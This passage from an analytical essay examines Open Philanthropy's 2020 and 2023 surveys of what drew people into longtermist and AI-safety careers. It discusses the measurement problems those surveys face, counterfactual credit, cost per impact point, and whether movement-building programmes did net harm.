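The open survey found a similar mixture of praise and complaint. Personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were the most common positive influences, and also the most common answers when people were asked what had harmed their involvement in effective altruism, chosen by 13.2% and 9.6% of respondents. More than half (57.5%) said that nothing on the list had. Much of this overlap is probably due to exposure, as *EA Survey 2020* suggests, since an influence can only harm people who have come across it. Exposure may also help explain why highly engaged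 people in that survey were more likely than others to name LessWrong as a negative influence. It explains Rose's result less convincingly, because the sentiment score leaves out everyone who felt neutral or did not answer, and so does not change simply because more people have come across an influence.

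## How was it used, and how far can it guide funding?

Open Philanthropy announced no change to its grants when it published the survey. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose describes the results as inputs to the funder's models of what works, to be used alongside many other kinds of evidence. The team first publicly described what it did with such research in March 2022, in Zabel's update on its work.

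### Less evaluating, more creating

By then, Zabel wrote, the team was spending less time judging whether opportunities were worth funding and more time creating them, for example by offering scholarships and grants for developing university courses. One reason was research, apparently including this survey, which suggested that past grants were mostly bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. Enough people whose work the advisers rated highly had said that the funded projects helped them significantly, some before seeing any names.

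Another reason was that Zabel knew the grantees better by 2022, and thought that a fifth evaluation of the same organisation is much less informative than the first. Much more money had also become available for longtermist work. If a grant will clear the funding bar anyway, there is little point in spending weeks working out by how much.

The team's commitments more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, and by March 2022 it had committed more than $65 million for that year. Nothing links this growth to the survey in particular. The available money was also rising, and the team was hiring.

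The survey's clearest influence was on work with high-school students, which Rose found more promising after reading the answers. Zabel expected the team to do more of it, and thought the team's published and unpublished research had shifted some other organisations towards it too. The survey's evidence for such work was among its weakest, because it came from adults guessing what would have suited them at 16. By 2026 Asya Bergal, who works on the same team, thought that the possibility of advanced AI arriving soon counted somewhat against work with people that young.

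### The 2023 survey

The team ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal published its main table in March 2026. Respondents named the four main influences on their careers without a list to choose from, and 60% of the 329 included a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often (25% of respondents), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%), and Yudkowsky's writings (11%).

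Bergal lists several reasons to treat the results with caution. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, so some programmes may have helped choose the people who rated them. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

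A list of names changed the results again, as it had in 2020. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 fundraising appeal from the organisation that runs LessWrong, gives rounded counts from a question that asked for a top four after showing respondents many names:

| | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
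| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |

We would expect every count to rise, because answers like "my partner" no longer competed, but the count for university groups rose by about a tenth while Open Philanthropy's more than quadrupled. In *Rekindling the Fire*, Jessica McCurdy, who was CEA's head of groups, used unreleased results, apparently from this survey, to encourage people to run groups. McCurdy said that university groups had received more mentions than any other community-building effort. This is true of the unprompted answers, but 80,000 Hours was well ahead on the prompted ones.

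The 2023 percentages can't be compared directly with the much lower ones from 2020, because they measure different things. For 2020, Rose divided an influence's mentions by all 867 listings, while for 2023, Bergal divided by the number of respondents. If everyone in 2023 listed four things, the 82 people who named university groups made up 25% of respondents but supplied only about 6% of the listings. The categories also changed. In 2020, student and local groups were a single item, and CEA's score included its conferences.

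Bergal uses the survey to support an argument for capacity-building. The argument is that if you persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem, you may nearly double what you would have achieved alone. This depends on how good your own work would have been and on whether people like your friend can be persuaded. On persuasion, Bergal takes the survey and many conversations as evidence that fairly simple programmes reliably change careers.

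Bergal goes further, arguing that many of the people now joining large AI safety organisations would do more good by founding capacity-building ones or joining them early. The survey gives little support for that, because it didn't compare the two kinds of work, and Bergal acknowledges relying on intuitions rather than a rigorous method. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that people capable of founding capacity-building organisations should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many of the new hires could found one.

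### People who never arrived

A survey of people who entered a field misses those whom a programme drove away. Suppose programme X brings ten people into longtermist work and drives away 15 who would otherwise have joined, while Y brings in eight and drives away nobody. X makes the field five people smaller and Y makes it eight people larger, but X ranks first in the survey because ten respondents credit it and only eight credit Y.

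Rose acknowledges that the data is mostly about success stories, with very little about people who started down this path and then left it. The questionnaire did ask about harm, and people who were only partly put off could still have taken part. But we would expect few negative ratings from these respondents even if some programmes had repelled many people, so the rarity of such ratings is not very reassuring. A grantmaker on the team later accepted that much of this applied to both surveys, noting that respondents were selected for having been helped and doubting that the questions about harm measured it well.

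Bergal accepts that capacity-building can misrepresent ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or empower people who make things worse. Bergal's best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about the movement's whole record, and a funder choosing between two options needs to know which of them is doing the harm. Zabel, looking back over the team's grants in 2022, recalled a small number that had been actively and meaningfully harmful, about as many as the big opportunities the team had missed.

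Starting with a programme's members, rather than with people who succeeded in the field, helps show how much difference the programme makes. For its review of 2020, CEA surveyed 145 members of groups that ten of its larger 2019 grants had supported. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism, and rated the group's probable influence on each as weak (64), moderate (19) or strong (three). By its estimate, the groups had made at least a moderate difference to about 15% of those surveyed. CEA was grading its own grants, and the survey probably missed people who came to one meeting and disliked it. Even so, this figure is more useful than a count of successful people who mention a group, because it includes members for whom the group did little.

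### One career, several claims

To know what a programme achieved, we need its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Rose and Zabel asked respondents whether something else could have had a similar effect, but none of the four published measures uses the answers. Open Philanthropy also says the survey required a lot of difficult introspection and counterfactual reasoning.

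Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Bergal an example of how hard it is to know what would have happened otherwise. A call with 80,000 Hours made Nanda less perfectionist about AI safety careers and led to introductions to people in the field. Nanda already knew some of them but hadn't had the initiative to get in touch. Nanda might have written to them a few months later anyway, but nobody, including Nanda, can know that.

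Adding up the credit would be a problem even with perfect knowledge of each influence's effect. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS, a programme that gives new AI safety researchers mentors and time to develop their ideas. He also said that philanthropic funding had provided its starting capital. If both were necessary, MATS and the funders can each truthfully claim to have caused Apollo, and a funder who adds up the claims will count two Apollos. Rose's count of free-text mentions has the same problem, because it credits both in full. The other three measures avoid it by dividing up a fixed total. But if MATS and the funders each get half the credit, a funder will underestimate the loss from closing MATS, which would be the whole of Apollo. A funder can also overestimate an influence's effect. If two friends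 would each have recommended the same book, both may get credit, although removing one recommendation would have changed nothing.

Overlap of this kind is common. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users, 59% said CEA had also influenced their career plans. Asked for the most influential resource, 61% picked 80,000 Hours and 7% picked CEA. The gap is much smaller in Bergal's table, where 66 people named 80,000 Hours and 38 named CEA's conferences alone. The questions differed, but much of the wider gap in the 80,000 Hours survey is presumably because it asked its own users.

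Experiments can test career advice without asking people to guess what they would have done otherwise. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, ran randomised trials of a one-hour careers call and a nine-week online course (both lengths are approximate). The calls were similar to those that 80,000 Hours and local group organisers give. The organisation found tentative evidence that both services helped, but warned that methodological difficulties meant the results were not very conclusive. The trials offer modest support for the idea that career advice works, but they were in a different cause and don't directly show what effect student groups or conferences have.

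Neither of Open Philanthropy's surveys compared people a programme had accepted with those it had rejected. Rejected applicants would be an imperfect comparison group, because applying can itself affect someone. The Center on Long-Term Risk rejected Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, but he told Bergal that applying was one of the significant influences on his career because it introduced him to the ideas of researchers in the field.

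### The next dollar

Rose's published scores ignore cost, but Open Philanthropy made private estimates that took it into account. Lightcone Infrastructure published this table from the 2020 survey:

| Organisation | Approximate cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for high-school students | $9 |
| LessWrong since 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA and the EA Forum | $223 |
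| CFAR | $273 |

80,000 Hours and CEA were both among the leading influences, but a point cost two and a half times as much at CEA. LessWrong, in the second tier, cost about half as much per point as 80,000 Hours. All the problems with the points and the weights also affect these figures. SPARC's figure also leaves out the value of its volunteers' time, although volunteers did most of the work. That is a serious omission if Zabel was right that capable people's time was scarcer than money.

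Even when a program's average cost is low, the next dollar may achieve less than the average. Zabel thought that 80,000 Hours' advising achieved more per dollar than the team's scholarships, but that it couldn't absorb much more money. So the team had good reason to fund scholarships even though they were worse on average. Similarly, one of the funder's grantmakers admired LessWrong's record but guessed that its returns diminish more steeply than many other grantees', perhaps by a factor of three to ten, and called those numbers very made-up. Most of the site's value comes from what its users write, so doubling its budget wouldn't double its value.

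Past results are an even weaker guide to future ones for books and blogs. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings scored very well, but a funder can infer little from that about what the next author will achieve. Bergal says that most creators of writing or video should expect to reach few people, though a few pieces have enormous influence, and that events and training programmes can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. A funder might therefore reasonably prefer a decent workshop to a decent book, even though the best books have outscored most workshops.

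Lightcone did a similar cost calculation with the prompted answers from 2023, dividing each count by a rough estimate of spending. It got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, about 5 for university groups and 3.6 for the EA Global conferences. Lightcone called this an abuse of numbers and claimed only to be competitive with the best. Even that claim depends on whether one uses the prompted or the unprompted question. If we divide Bergal's unprompted counts by the same spending estimates, university groups lead with about 4.6, followed by 80,000 Hours with about 3.4, and Lightcone and the conferences with about 2 each.

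A good score didn't guarantee a grant either. According to Lightcone, Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund it, for reasons mostly unrelated to cost-effectiveness.

### Influence and benefit

A programme can change many careers for the worse. A donor who, with their partner, was among 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018 made this point when explaining why the organisation was no longer on their shortlist. The donor thought its influence was obvious and surveys confirming it were therefore irrelevant. 80,000 Hours ranks AI well above other causes, so it can draw people away from work that others consider more valuable.

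The donor invented two people to illustrate this. Alice plans to give part of her income to charity until 80,000 Hours convinces her that her career matters far more. She can't get any of the jobs it recommends, and ends up neither donating nor doing the work. Bob leaves a cause where he was doing good to take an AI job that suits him less, and admits when pressed that it's unclear what the job achieves. Open Philanthropy would probably never have invited Alice to take its survey. It might have invited Bob, who would have given 80,000 Hours a high score.

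The donor reported meeting far more Alices and Bobs than in earlier years, but accepted that this might reflect the donor's own circle. An 80,000 Hours employee replied that it was reasonable to disagree about the priority of AI, and that the organisation's advice does stress personal fit, though perhaps not enough. In the open EA Survey of 2022, 28.6% of people who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the highest rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. This is a partial defence of 80,000 Hours, because it was bringing in plenty of people who cared about other causes, but we can't tell whether those who switched to AI should have stayed where they were.

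One commenter on Bergal's LessWrong post, who shares Open Philanthropy's concern about AI, argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. If those companies count as results of capacity-building, the commenter argued, it has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks, and that without this movement the world would be facing the same risks more blindly. Bergal also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones may have, because so much money and talent now flows into AI anyway.

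Anyone who sides with the commenter should also discount OpenAI's high weighted scores in the 2020 survey.

Commenters also discussed whether today's programmes train people who go on to make AI more powerful. Their figures for MATS suggest that between eight and 35 times as many of its alumni work in safety as in advancing AI's capabilities. One commenter argued that even an equal split would help, because safety has far fewer researchers. If there were 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. That helps only if the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is that powerful systems arrive too soon, 500 more people building them could make things worse.

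Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought it plausible though not obvious that capacity-building had been strongly harmful overall. Lightcone's fundraising appeal describes the harms of its wider social circle as comparable in size to the benefits. But Habryka thinks some of this work is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he expects harm from work that mainly moves people into places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good from work that mainly moves them into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Under Rose's scoring, a programme of either kind could earn the same number of points.
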